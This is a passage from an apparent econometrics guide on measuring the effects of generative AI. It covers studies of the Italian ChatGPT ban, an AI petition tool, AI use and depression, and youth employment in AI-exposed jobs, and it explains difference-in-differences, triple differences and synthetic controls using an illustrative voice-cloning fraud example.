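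*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which supersedes the first paper, reached a very different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky added Spain, increased the sample to over 36,000 users and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it, stopping there because Good Friday came next. The ban had no significant effect on overall output, and the estimates rule out a fall of more than about 4%. Among people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, output rose by about 10% in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. More experienced users closed somewhat fewer reported problems. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code or distracting them.

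In the first paper, the ban seemed to halve output. In the second, by the same two researchers, the same ban seemed to raise output for some users and leave the total unchanged. The second paper deserves more weight because it covers more users and an extra country, and because its pattern did not appear when the researchers tested two false start dates, one a week before the ban and one in the week before Easter 2022. Dropping any one comparison country also made little difference. Still, the difference between the papers shows how much results can depend on the choice of outcome and sample when the "after" period lasts only days.

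Many Italians also got around the ban. Using other EU countries as the comparison, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian interest in VPNs on Google's search index rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day and averaged 21 points higher over the week. Because people who search for a VPN may not use one, they also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Ordinary Tor connections barely changed, but connections through "bridges", which are harder to block, rose by about 10%. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. The study therefore measures the effect of making one chatbot harder to reach, rather than the effect of losing all access to AI.

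There is evidence that the ban did reduce financial analysts' use of generative AI. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same companies. During the ban, detectors found less AI-written text in the Italian analysts' work, and the Italian analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than the foreign ones. News about a company reaches both groups, so it can't explain the difference, but an event that affected only Italy, such as a public holiday, could.

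An earlier paper from the same group, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), compared companies within Italy instead. During the ban, shares in companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than shares in less exposed companies. It is hard to treat this gap as the value of a month's access to a chatbot, because share prices reflect expected profits for years ahead and investors may have been reacting to the prospect of stricter regulation.

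### Why removing a tool differs from introducing it

The effect of a ban is the reverse of the effect of the tool only if people go back to doing what they did before they had it. A fraudster who loses access to a voice-cloning website still has the recordings, the scripts and perhaps a copy of the software. In the running example, voice cloning added 300 reports a month, but a month-long ban might remove only 60. A researcher who took 60 as the tool's effect would miss four-fifths of the harm.

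The effect of a ban can also overstate the harm that cloning added. A gang that replaced its best impersonators with software can't rehire them in a week. Impostor fraud might then fall from 1,500 reports a month to 1,100, below the 1,200 there would have been if cloning had never arrived. The ban would have cut reports by 400 a month, although cloning had added only 300.

Adjusting to a ban can itself reduce output. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky thought Italian programmers had probably lost output because they spent time getting round the ban, not because they were working without ChatGPT. That kind of loss doesn't occur when a tool is introduced, so it is better to estimate the effect of an introduction by studying one than by studying a ban.

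### An AI writing tool that reached Australia late

Change.org launched its AI petition-writing tool in stages, which allowed a comparison between countries that had it and one that didn't yet. The tool drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The company tested it on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada from April to September 2023, launched it fully in those countries in October, and brought it to Australia in late December. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) collected 1.5 million petitions and compared the four countries. They left out the test period because they couldn't tell who had the tool.

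| | Level before | Change due to access | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +54 words | 47 to 60 |
| Median reading level | US grade 8 | +1.5 grades | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Average similarity between petitions | 0.240 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | not stated for this period | −2.5 percentage points | −6.4 to +1.3 |

Petitions became longer, harder to read and more alike, but no more successful. Of these changes, the growing similarity comes closest to a harm, if officials find it easier to ignore petitions that sound alike.

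Australians could still paste in text from ChatGPT. In the week of 11 December, a detector that the researchers had built for the site's tool classed 67.9% of petitions in the three launch countries as AI-generated, and 27.7% of those in Australia. Some of the Australian detections will be false alarms, but the study clearly measures the effect of building AI into the site when other chatbots were already available. The launch raised the share of AI-written petitions by about 40 percentage points, so if the tool affected comments only through the petitions written with it, a fall of 2.5 points across all petitions would mean a fall of about 6 points among the additional AI-written ones.

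Relying on Australia alone is risky. Australians voted in a referendum on an Indigenous advisory body twelve days after the full launch elsewhere. The vote might well have changed what they petitioned about and how many people commented. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but their earlier trends didn't match those of the launch countries well enough for the main analysis. Corpus and colleagues included them in a weighted comparison and got similar results. Australia could serve as a comparison for the wording of petitions, but it was a poor match on the number of people writing them, so for that outcome the researchers projected past patterns forward and found no clear change.

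The late launch in Australia allows a second test. If the tool caused the difference in length, Australian petitions should grow by about 54 words when it launches there, closing the gap. That result would make an outside event a less likely explanation, because the event would have to lengthen petitions in three countries in October and in the fourth in late December. The researchers extended the analysis to the end of December and found that the gap in style narrowed in the last two weeks. Over the following year, the countries again moved in parallel.

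They judged the later convergence by eye. A formal test would subtract the change in the three launch countries from the change in Australia. This requires the effect in the launch countries to have levelled off. If American petitions were still growing by 10 words because of the tool, a true rise of 54 words in Australia would look like 44. Christmas also fell in those last two weeks, so January and February would be better for the second test.

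### Offenders in one country, victims in another

Someone who uses an AI tool to write a petition usually wants it to appear in their own country. A fraudster may live thousands of miles from the victim. The police record the crime where the victim lives, but access to the software matters where the offender lives. A country's exposure is therefore

exposure = sum over all countries of (share of the fraud committed from there × access there),

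where access is 1 if offenders in that country can get the software and 0 if they can't.

Suppose that offenders in the home country commit 40% of its impostor fraud in the running example, and call centres in a distant country commit the other 60%. The researcher compares the home country with a neighbouring country that has the same language but blocks voice-cloning software. In the neighbouring country, the same call centres commit 60% of the fraud, local offenders commit 30%, and offenders from the home country commit 10%. Impostor fraud would have grown by 20% in both countries without cloning, and each offender who gets the software commits 25% more fraud.

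| Who can get the software | True effect at home, reports a month | Growth in the neighbouring country | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home offenders only | 120 | 23% | 90 |
| Home offenders and the call centres | 300 | 41% | 90 |
| The call centres only | 180 | 38% | 0 |
| Everyone, because the block fails | 300 | 50% | 0 |

In the second row, the police again record 1,500 reports. The neighbour's block works perfectly, but fraud there still rises because the call centres have the software. Subtracting that rise removes the call centres' contribution from the estimate, which comes out at 90 reports when the true effect is 300. The estimate is also 90 in the first row, where the true effect is only 120, so the two countries' police totals can't show how far the estimate falls short.

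Estimating the harm from the effect of a ban would be misleading in the same way. If the first country banned the software and every offender there obeyed, impostor fraud would fall from 1,500 to 1,380 reports. Someone who attributed only those 120 reports to cloning would miss the 180 that come from abroad.

One remedy is to sort cases by the offender's location, much as Bertomeu and colleagues separated Italian analysts from foreign ones covering the same companies. This is difficult for phone fraud because callers disguise their numbers, and the bank account that receives the money often belongs to a paid intermediary. Arrests show where some offenders live, but probably overrepresent those within reach of the local police.

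Language may offer a better comparison than legal access. If the software can't produce convincing Icelandic, it is of little use against Icelanders wherever the caller is. Exposure then depends on the victims' language, which is known. But call centres may move staff from languages the software can't handle to those it can. If this cut growth in fraud against Icelanders from 20% to 15%, the expected figure for the first country would be 1,150 reports, and the estimated effect 350 instead of 300. Speakers of small languages may also attract few foreign fraudsters to begin with, in which case shocks such as a new wave of call centres would affect English speakers but not them.

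### Drawing conclusions from one treated place

The Stack Overflow study has hundreds of weekly observations but only one treated site. Its standard errors allow all the weeks in a month to share a shock but treat different months as independent. A slump that affected only Stack Overflow and lasted half a year would violate that assumption, and more weeks of data from the same slump would not fix the problem.

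A stricter test treats each site as a single observation, its change from before the release to after it:

t = (d − m) / (s × √(1 + 1/k)).

Here d is the change on the treated site, m is the average change on the k comparison sites, and s is the standard deviation of those changes. The test assumes that the treated site fluctuates about as much as the others. With four comparison sites, t must exceed 3.18 to be significant at the 5% level. For a fall of 0.163, s must be below about 0.046, so the four sites' changes would have to lie within a few percentage points of one another, which is demanding for sites as small as Segmentfault and MathOverflow. The fall of 25% reached by late April would be significant with s as high as 0.08.

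Adding comparison sites helps only up to a point. The square root can't fall below 1, because no number of other sites can show what else was happening on Stack Overflow.

The Italian studies have a similar problem. Their standard errors treat each GitHub user as independent, but a national strike or a spell of good weather affects thousands of Italian users at once. For the ban, 36,000 users in four countries are in some ways closer to four observations than to 36,000. The petition study also has only four countries and so has the same limit, although Corpus and colleagues checked their results with standard errors grouped by country.

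A researcher can avoid some of these assumptions by pretending that each comparison place in turn was the treated one, then ranking the real estimate among the results. If the real estimate is the most extreme of five, its p-value is 1/5, or 0.2, the lowest possible with five places. With four countries the minimum is 0.25. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 comparison places in addition to the treated one. The analysis of VPN searches, which covered 25 EU countries, could in principle reach 0.04 this way.

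Four countries are sometimes enough to show an effect. A 49% rise in the length of petitions, visible every week after the launch and absent before it, is convincing without a p-value. Most changes in crime figures are more like the fall of 2.5 percentage points in comments, which is not convincing without one.

Few researchers will find 19 countries that record impostor fraud in the same way. It may be more practical to study a few countries where the capability launched at different times. Suppose three countries got voice-cloning software in different years of the same decade, and in each one impostor fraud rose most, relative to the others, in the year the software arrived. If the countries were independent and every year were equally likely to bring the largest rise, all three would match by chance about once in a thousand times.

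## User groups and occupations as the comparison

When an AI tool reaches every country in the same week, researchers can still compare people within one country. They can compare people who use the tool with people who don't, but whatever led people to use it may also affect the outcome. Alternatively, they can compare people in jobs that are more and less exposed to the tool. Researchers assign these groups, usually from a list of the tasks in each job, so a person's enthusiasm for the tool doesn't determine their group. But more exposed jobs also differ from other jobs in pay, education and sensitivity to interest rates, and many people in them never use the tool.

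### People who choose to use AI

Let U be 1 for users and 0 for non-users. The gap between the two groups is

E[Y | U = 1] − E[Y | U = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | U = 1] + (E[Y(0) | U = 1] − E[Y(0) | U = 0]).

The first term on the right is the effect of AI on its users. The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference between users and non-users that would have existed if nobody had used AI. If people who sleep badly are more likely to use chatbots, users will be more depressed than non-users even if chatbots are harmless.

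Two studies of American adults, by largely the same researchers, show how the estimated harm can depend on the comparison. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, January 2026) reports on an internet survey covering all 50 states. *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, May 2026) reports on people followed over several waves of a survey. The table also draws on HealthDay's *Greater Generative AI Use Tied to More Depressive Symptoms* (2026) and Harvard Kennedy School's *How is AI use connected with depression?*.

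| | January survey | May emulated trial |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | AI use and symptoms in the same survey | AI use first, symptoms at a later wave |
| Sample | 20,847 people | 19,099 people, of whom 3,109 returned |
| Frequent use | At least daily (10.3%) | At least several times a week (15.0%) |
| Result for frequent users | 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression | 0.18 points lower on a 27-point scale of symptoms |
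| Uncertainty | Statistically significant | 95% interval from −0.94 to +0.59 |

If 20% of the other adults had at least moderate depression, 30% higher odds would put the figure for daily users at about 24.5%. The association was stronger among people aged 45 to 64, with 50% higher odds for daily users.

Frequent use was more common among men, younger adults, city dwellers and people with more education or income. Men and richer people tend to report less depression, while younger adults tend to report more, so these traits alone don't show which way selection would bias a raw comparison. Researchers can adjust for these traits, but it's much harder to adjust for a recent divorce or a recent period of loneliness.

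The May study was a target trial emulation. Researchers using this method describe the randomised trial they would like to run, then imitate it with existing data, weighting people so that the comparison groups are as alike as possible at the start. Participants reported their AI use before the follow-up, so their later symptoms couldn't have caused it, but people who were already becoming depressed could still have turned to chatbots. Comparing changes in symptoms also removes any constant gap between frequent users and everyone else, as difference-in-differences does for two crimes.

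Perlis and colleagues think confounding may explain the earlier findings, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression*. That is plausible, but the May result doesn't show that AI has no effect. By a standard conversion, 30% higher odds corresponds to about 0.14 standard deviations, or roughly 0.9 points if the standard deviation of the scores is 6 points. The interval excludes an average effect that large, but not an effect half that size. The two studies also defined frequent use differently, so some people in the May study's comparison group probably used AI every week.

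Serious harm to a few people could also go unnoticed. If AI raised the scores of one frequent user in 50 by ten points, the average for frequent users would rise by only 0.2 points, well inside the interval. Perlis and colleagues looked for groups that reacted differently and found no significant evidence of any (p = 0.81). But if frequent users were as likely to return as everyone else, the follow-up included only about 470 of them, and only about nine would have had the ten-point rise.

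Losing 84% of the sample is a more basic weakness. If people whose mood got worse were less likely to answer another survey, and AI had worsened the mood of some of them, the study would miss part of the harm. It could also miss earlier harm, because some frequent users had probably been using chatbots for more than a year when the first wave began in June 2024, and any early effect would already be in their starting scores. A trial that randomly assigned people to stop using AI for a month would avoid the selection problem. Harvard Kennedy School mentions two such trials for social media, in which abstaining had a positive but very modest effect for some people.

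### Young workers in exposed jobs

Studies of employment compare occupations more often than users. The best known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, an American payroll company. The August 2026 version covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month, at firms that were in the data throughout. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by how far a chatbot could help with their tasks, based on ratings by GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

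Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (1 − 0.89/1.10). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in exposed occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at the firms studied grew.

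The older workers act much like a negative control outcome, because a shock that hit software development or customer service as a whole should have reduced jobs for 40-year-olds as well as 23-year-olds. The next table shows percentage-point differences in employment growth between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Characteristics held constant | Ages 22–25 | 95% interval | Ages 35–40 |
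|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −25 to −11 | +0.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 | −1.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 | +1.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 | +1.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 | +1.4 |

Controlling for education changes the estimate most, cutting it in half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two interpretations. If something other than AI hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is better. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university, education is part of how AI affects jobs, and controlling for it removes some of the effect. It is hard to tell from the data which interpretation is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves few similar occupations to compare.

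Young people in exposed jobs may also have worked for firms that were struggling for other reasons. To deal with this, the researchers compare occupations within the same firm:

ln E[employment in firm f, fifth q, month t] = α(f, q) + β(f, t) + γ(q, t).

α accounts for the firm's usual mix of jobs, and β for anything that changes its employment of young people in all occupations by the same percentage in a given month. The estimate is γ, the remaining change in employment in each fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. By June 2026, γ was about −7 log points for the most exposed fifth (p = 0.03) and −11 for the second most exposed (p = 0.003).

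Estimates that control for shocks to each firm have been less stable than the simple gap. The November 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* led with such an estimate, a 16% decline. The first release, in August 2025, gave a decline of 11.7 log points for the most exposed fifth. Under the same rules for choosing firms, the updated data give a decline of 5.3 log points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The researchers had meanwhile improved the matching of job titles to exposure scores and filled in missing occupations. They now emphasise the 19% gap because it requires no modelling choices, but it doesn't control for shocks to firms.

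Even a stable within-firm estimate would leave out some of AI's possible effects. If a firm used AI to cut young staff equally in every occupation, β would absorb the whole cut. γ would also still include a shock that hit programmers at every firm and no other occupation.

### Interest rates and pandemic hiring

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue that the decline began too early for AI to be the main cause. They found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates that March, but ChatGPT didn't come out until November. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations were in information, finance or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed. Iscenko and Curto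 Millet consider these industries particularly sensitive to borrowing costs.

In a reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Controlling for this sensitivity barely changes the estimate, as the table shows. However, the sensitivity measure is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. It is more persuasive that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked.

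The researchers accept in their reply that other factors probably explain at least some of the decline before 2024. In the version of the analysis available when they replied, the within-firm decline became notable only in 2024. A study that attributed the whole decline since November 2022 to AI would therefore probably exaggerate AI's effect.

Employers may also have hired too many people during the pandemic and then returned to normal staffing. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–19 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise by November 2022. The other 17 points took relative employment well below its 2018–19 level, which a return to normal staffing doesn't explain. Remote work or poorer schooling may still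 have lowered the normal level for young graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link with AI in data from online profiles and job advertisements, but not in their own data.

The size of the gap may also be specific to the firms in the sample. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with an interval from slightly below zero to 5.5 points. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services and disagree most for education, health and public administration. If some young workers found jobs at new firms that don't use ADP, the payroll data would show a loss of employment that was only a shift between firms.

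### Employers that adopted AI

If AI caused the decline, the decline should be larger at employers that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because they linked a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to official employment records. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and office clerks.

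Early-career employment in exposed occupations was falling in Denmark too. But the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at workplaces that didn't, even when the encouragement came with an in-house chatbot and training. Among individual workers, the estimated effects of chatbot use on earnings and hours were close to zero, and the intervals excluded average effects larger than 2%.

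This is strong evidence against the explanation that employers who adopted chatbots replaced their junior workers with them before 2025, but weaker evidence about AI in general. Even where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used them at work and 7% used them daily. Where employers encouraged use and provided a company chatbot and training, 28% used them daily. Comparing the two groups of workplaces therefore measures the effect of 21 more daily users per 100 workers, not the effect of having AI compared with not having it.

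Some effects would also reach employers that don't use AI. A translation agency that doesn't use chatbots may hire fewer juniors because its clients now translate their own letters with AI. Comparing it with an agency that uses AI would leave that loss out of the estimated effect. The Danish records end in December 2024, and much of the American decline came later.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms in the United States and reached the opposite conclusion. In the May 2026 version of their paper, they report that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for people to integrate AI into its business. Such firms have probably gone further than a Danish office that only encourages chatbot use, which could explain the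 different results. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, just as people do, and those that advertise for AI integrators may also be reorganising in other ways that could reduce junior hiring.

Workers can also change groups after adopting AI. In Denmark, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have switched occupation since the tools arrived, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. Chatbots may have helped them get better jobs, or ambitious people may be more likely both to try chatbots and to change jobs. Either way, anyone who grouped workers by current occupation would be comparing different people before and after the tools arrived.

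### Freelancers who change category

Freelancers can switch occupations more easily because they can quickly start offering a new service. Hui, Reshef and Zhou, in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, studied the freelance marketplace Upwork. After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in more affected occupations, such as writing, got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less, relative to freelancers in less affected ones. The researchers found similar effects after image generators came out. This makes a coincidence less likely, since an unrelated shock would have to hit different occupations at different times.

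Suppose there are 1,000 writers and 1,000 video editors, and each group gets 1,000 jobs a month. ChatGPT removes 100 writing jobs and doesn't affect the demand for video editing. Fifty writers switch to editing and win 40 jobs that the existing editors would otherwise have had. The estimate then depends on whether the researcher counts the jobs in each occupation or the jobs won by each original group of workers.

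| What the researcher counts | Writing | Video editing | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in each category | −10% | 0% | −10 points |
| Jobs per freelancer, by category before the release | −6% | −4% | −2 points |
| Jobs per freelancer, by current category | −5.3% | −4.8% | −0.5 points |

The original writers lost 60 jobs and the original editors lost 40, all because of ChatGPT. Subtracting the editors' loss from the writers' leaves a difference of 20, which hides most of the harm to both groups. Sorting freelancers by their current category hides nearly all of it, because freelancers who switched categories spread the shortage of work almost evenly between the two.

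Switching therefore invalidates the comparison between freelancers, and in this example it makes the harm look smaller. Counting jobs in each category gives the right answer for writing, but only because clients' demand for editing stayed the same. If clients used the money they saved on writing to buy more videos, editing jobs would rise and the estimated loss in writing would be too large.

Freelancers who move into the comparison categories are less likely to bias a study that covers only the first few months, since a copywriter needs time to build a reputation as a video editor. To check for this bias, a researcher could count how many freelancers took jobs outside their old category, then repeat the analysis using only comparison categories that few writers could enter, such as architectural drawing.

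### Adding a third difference

Young and older workers can be combined in one estimate. Let Δ be the change in the logarithm of employment over time. The triple difference is

(Δ young, exposed − Δ young, other) − (Δ older, exposed − Δ older, other).

The first bracket is an ordinary difference-in-differences for young workers. The second is the same calculation for older workers, which estimates the bias in the first.

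Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, made this calculation with government employment records for 21 American states. They compared industries rather than occupations, and measured the change from the year ending in September 2022 to the last quarter of 2025.

| Change in log employment | Exposed industries | Other industries | Exposed minus other |
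|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24 | −0.143 | +0.082 | −0.225 |
| Ages 35–44 | +0.023 | +0.069 | −0.047 |
| Triple difference | | | −0.178 |

(The difference for ages 35–44 reflects rounding.) Employment of older workers also grew more slowly in exposed industries, by 0.047. The triple difference subtracts this gap, on the assumption that it reflects problems in those industries rather than an effect of AI on the young. The remaining shortfall is about 16% (e^−0.178 ≈ 0.84).

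Ordinary difference-in-differences would require exposed and other industries to have had parallel trends among young workers. The triple difference lets those trends diverge, as long as they would have diverged by the same amount among older workers:

E[Δ young, exposed − Δ young, other] = E[Δ older, exposed − Δ older, other], without AI.

The assumption is weaker in that it allows both comparisons to be biased, as long as the biases are equal. The assumption also requires that AI had no effect on the gap for older workers.

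A third difference can add noise because it uses two more estimated changes. If all four changes were independent and equally uncertain, the standard error would be 41% larger than for young workers alone. In Meng and Chen's data, the standard error instead fell from 0.057 to 0.046, because some of the random shocks affected both age groups in the same industries and cancelled out.

Earlier downturns are a useful test of the assumption. Meng and Chen applied the same exposure scores to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, when there was no generative AI. The triple differences were −0.168 and −0.193, about the same as the recent one. Young workers in exposed industries evidently fare worse in recessions, and subtracting the change for older workers doesn't remove that effect. However, exposed industries also lost older workers in those recessions, whereas recently their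 older workforce seems to have grown slightly. The recent figure is also well outside the range of about −0.08 to +0.08 that covers most periods without a recession. Since there was no recession after 2022, the result is harder to dismiss, but this doesn't show that AI caused it.

### When a third difference makes things worse

Suppose AI reduced young people's employment in exposed jobs by 10%. The table shows the estimates, in percentage points, if one other change happened at the same time.

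| What else happened | Young: exposed minus other | Older: exposed minus other | Triple difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates cut exposed jobs by 8 points at all ages | −18 | −8 | −10 |
| A hiring freeze in exposed jobs cut only the youngest group, by 8 points | −18 | 0 | −18 |
| AI raised older workers' employment in exposed jobs by 5% | −10 | +5 | −15 |
| Early retirement cut older workers in exposed jobs by 6 points | −10 | −6 | −4 |

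The third difference removes all the bias in the first row and none in the second. In the last two rows, the simpler comparison is correct, and the third difference introduces bias. In general, the third difference reduces bias only if the gap for older workers is in the same direction as the bias for young workers and less than twice as large.

Iscenko and Curto Millet give a reason to take the hiring freeze seriously. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and for a year it hires nobody and dismisses nobody. The group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by 25%, because its 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Each older group gains as many people from the group below as it loses, so its size doesn't change. If other occupations kept hiring as usual, the triple difference would be a 25% fall in young employment, even though AI played no part and no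 employer treated young applicants worse than older ones.

They also found that advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, as they would in a general hiring freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they see a similar divergence among people aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree, where exposed and other jobs rely more equally on new entrants. They also find that firms cut hiring of young people in exposed jobs by more than ordinary ageing would explain. A freeze could still account for part of the gap. Following the same people as they age, instead of counting whoever is 22 to 25 each year, would help separate the effect of a freeze from that of AI.

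The third row of the table may also describe something real. Meng and Chen repeated their analysis with the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, comparing ages 22–25 with ages 30–49. For July 2025 to September 2026, the gap for young workers was −0.077, but the triple difference was −0.127. The third difference enlarged the estimate because older workers' employment grew by 0.050 more in exposed occupations than in others. If those occupations were growing anyway, −0.127 is the better figure for the harm to young workers. If AI made experienced staff more valuable, the extra 0.050 is a gain for older workers, and the loss for the young is 0.077. The survey is weak evidence for either, since the triple difference shrank to −0.020 and was no longer significant when Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

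The same choice arises with voice cloning. Suppose impostor fraud rose by 60% among people whose relatives have many recordings online and by 35% among everyone else, a gap of 25 points. Prize-call fraud, which doesn't involve imitating a familiar voice, rose by 31% and 22% in the same two groups, a gap of 9 points. If families who post a lot had become quicker to report any phone fraud, taking the third difference would correctly remove those 9 points, leaving 16 as the effect of having more recordings online. But if prize-call gangs had bought a leaked list of a social network's users, the 9 points would be unrelated to impostor fraud, and 25 would be the better estimate.

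## Synthetic controls

A synthetic control is a weighted average of several comparison series, with the weights calculated to reproduce the target's past as closely as possible. In many of the studies so far, the researchers chose the weights themselves. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, for example, gave four websites a quarter of the weight each. Corpus and colleagues instead used a synthetic control to bring New Zealand and India into their study of petitions.

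The economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains how it works:

1. Assemble a donor pool, a set of series that the intervention did not affect.
2. Find the weights, none negative and together summing to one, that make the average of the donors track the target before the start date.
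3. Apply the same weights to the donors after the start date. The result is the estimated counterfactual.
4. Subtract it from the target. The gap is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the steps for each donor, as if the intervention had reached that donor instead. These placebo gaps show how large a gap can arise without any effect.

In the simplest version, the weights w minimise

Σ (Y₁ₜ − w₂Y₂ₜ − … − wₖYₖₜ)², with every wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σwⱼ = 1.

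Y₁ₜ is the target at time t, Y₂ₜ to Yₖₜ are the donors, and the first sum covers only the periods before the start date. Researchers can also choose the weights so that the weighted donors match the target on other characteristics, such as income or schooling.

The limits on the weights keep the counterfactual within the range of the donors. Abadie's main example is the effect of German reunification in 1990 on income per person in West Germany. The synthetic West Germany was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. An ordinary regression gave Greece a weight of −0.09, so faster growth in Greece would have lowered West Germany's expected income.

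### Three donors for impostor fraud

Suppose the donors for impostor fraud are text-message phishing, doorstep fraud and burglary. The crimes differ in size, so the table sets each to 100 in the year before voice cloning.

| | Three years before | Two years before | Year before | Year after | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impostor fraud | 76 | 88 | 100 | 150 | |
| Text-message phishing | 69 | 83 | 100 | 135 | 0.6 |
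| Doorstep fraud | 77.5 | 92.5 | 100 | 120 | 0.2 |
| Burglary | 95.5 | 98.5 | 100 | 105 | 0.2 |
| Synthetic impostor fraud | 76 | 88 | 100 | 126 | |

The weighted average matches all three earlier years exactly. For the year after, it is 0.6 × 135 + 0.2 × 120 + 0.2 × 105 = 126, or 1,260 reports a month. The estimated effect of voice cloning is therefore 240 reports a month.

For the placebo tests, the researcher builds a synthetic version of each donor from the other two. The gaps in the year after are +15 for text-message phishing, −3 for doorstep fraud and −15 for burglary, compared with +24 for impostor fraud. Impostor fraud has the largest gap of the four, so the p-value is 1/4, the lowest possible with three donors.

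Some of those placebo gaps come from a bad match rather than from anything that happened in the final year. Text-message phishing had been growing faster than both of the other donors, so no average of them could reproduce its past. Researchers therefore usually rank the series by a ratio:

r = typical size of the gap after the start date / typical size of the gap before it.

The typical size of the gap is the root mean squared prediction error, the square root of the average squared gap. The ratio is between 1.4 and 2.0 for each of the three donors. It is infinite for impostor fraud because the invented figures fit exactly. The p-value is the share of all the series, including the target, with a ratio at least as large as the target's. It would be an exact probability if the intervention had reached a series chosen at random. That is rarely the case, so the p-value mostly shows how unusual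 the target is among the available series.

### Why a close fit can mislead

A simplified version of Abadie's model shows why matching the past should help to predict the future:

Yⱼₜ(0) = δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ.

Here δₜ is anything that affects every crime equally, λₜ is a hidden influence that changes over time, such as how many people bank online, μⱼ is how strongly crime j responds to that influence, and εⱼₜ is random noise. If λₜ never changed, the crimes would follow parallel trends. A synthetic control allows λₜ to change, as long as the donors' average μ equals the target's. Nobody can observe μ, but if the donors' average has followed the target through many rises and falls in λₜ, its μ is probably close to the target's.

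With a short or noisy record, the weights may match the noise instead. This is overfitting, and the example above is an extreme case because it uses three donors to match three years. If police had recorded 740 impostor frauds a month in the earliest year rather than 760, the weight on doorstep fraud would have risen from 0.2 to 0.46. If they had recorded 780, it would have fallen to zero. The estimated effect stays between 231 and 251 reports across these cases, but it would have varied far more if doorstep fraud had risen sharply in the final year.

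A larger donor pool makes overfitting easier, because some combination of forty crimes will match almost any short series. *Bayesian Donor Set Selection in Synthetic Controls* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating which donors belong in the pool at the same time as their weights. *ClusterSC* (Rho, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first groups donors with similar histories and then uses only the group closest to the target.

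Abadie sets several conditions for using the method. The synthetic series should track the target closely over a long period, and if it can't, the researcher should use another method. The intervention should not have affected the donors. Researchers should drop any donor that suffered a large shock the target would not have shared. Finally, each donor should resemble the target, because an average of a very safe town and a very dangerous one may match a moderately safe town's past but predict its future poorly.

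A long record can mislead if the relationships between crimes have changed. For example, the relationship between impostor fraud and cheque fraud from before smartphones might no longer hold.

One useful check is to pretend the intervention happened earlier. When Abadie treated German reunification as if it had happened in 1980, the synthetic series still tracked West Germany until about 1990 and then diverged. Another check is to drop each donor in turn and see whether the result still holds.

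The weights depend only on data from before the start date, so a researcher could publish them before a company releases a new model. This would prevent the researcher from choosing the donor pool based on the estimate it produces.

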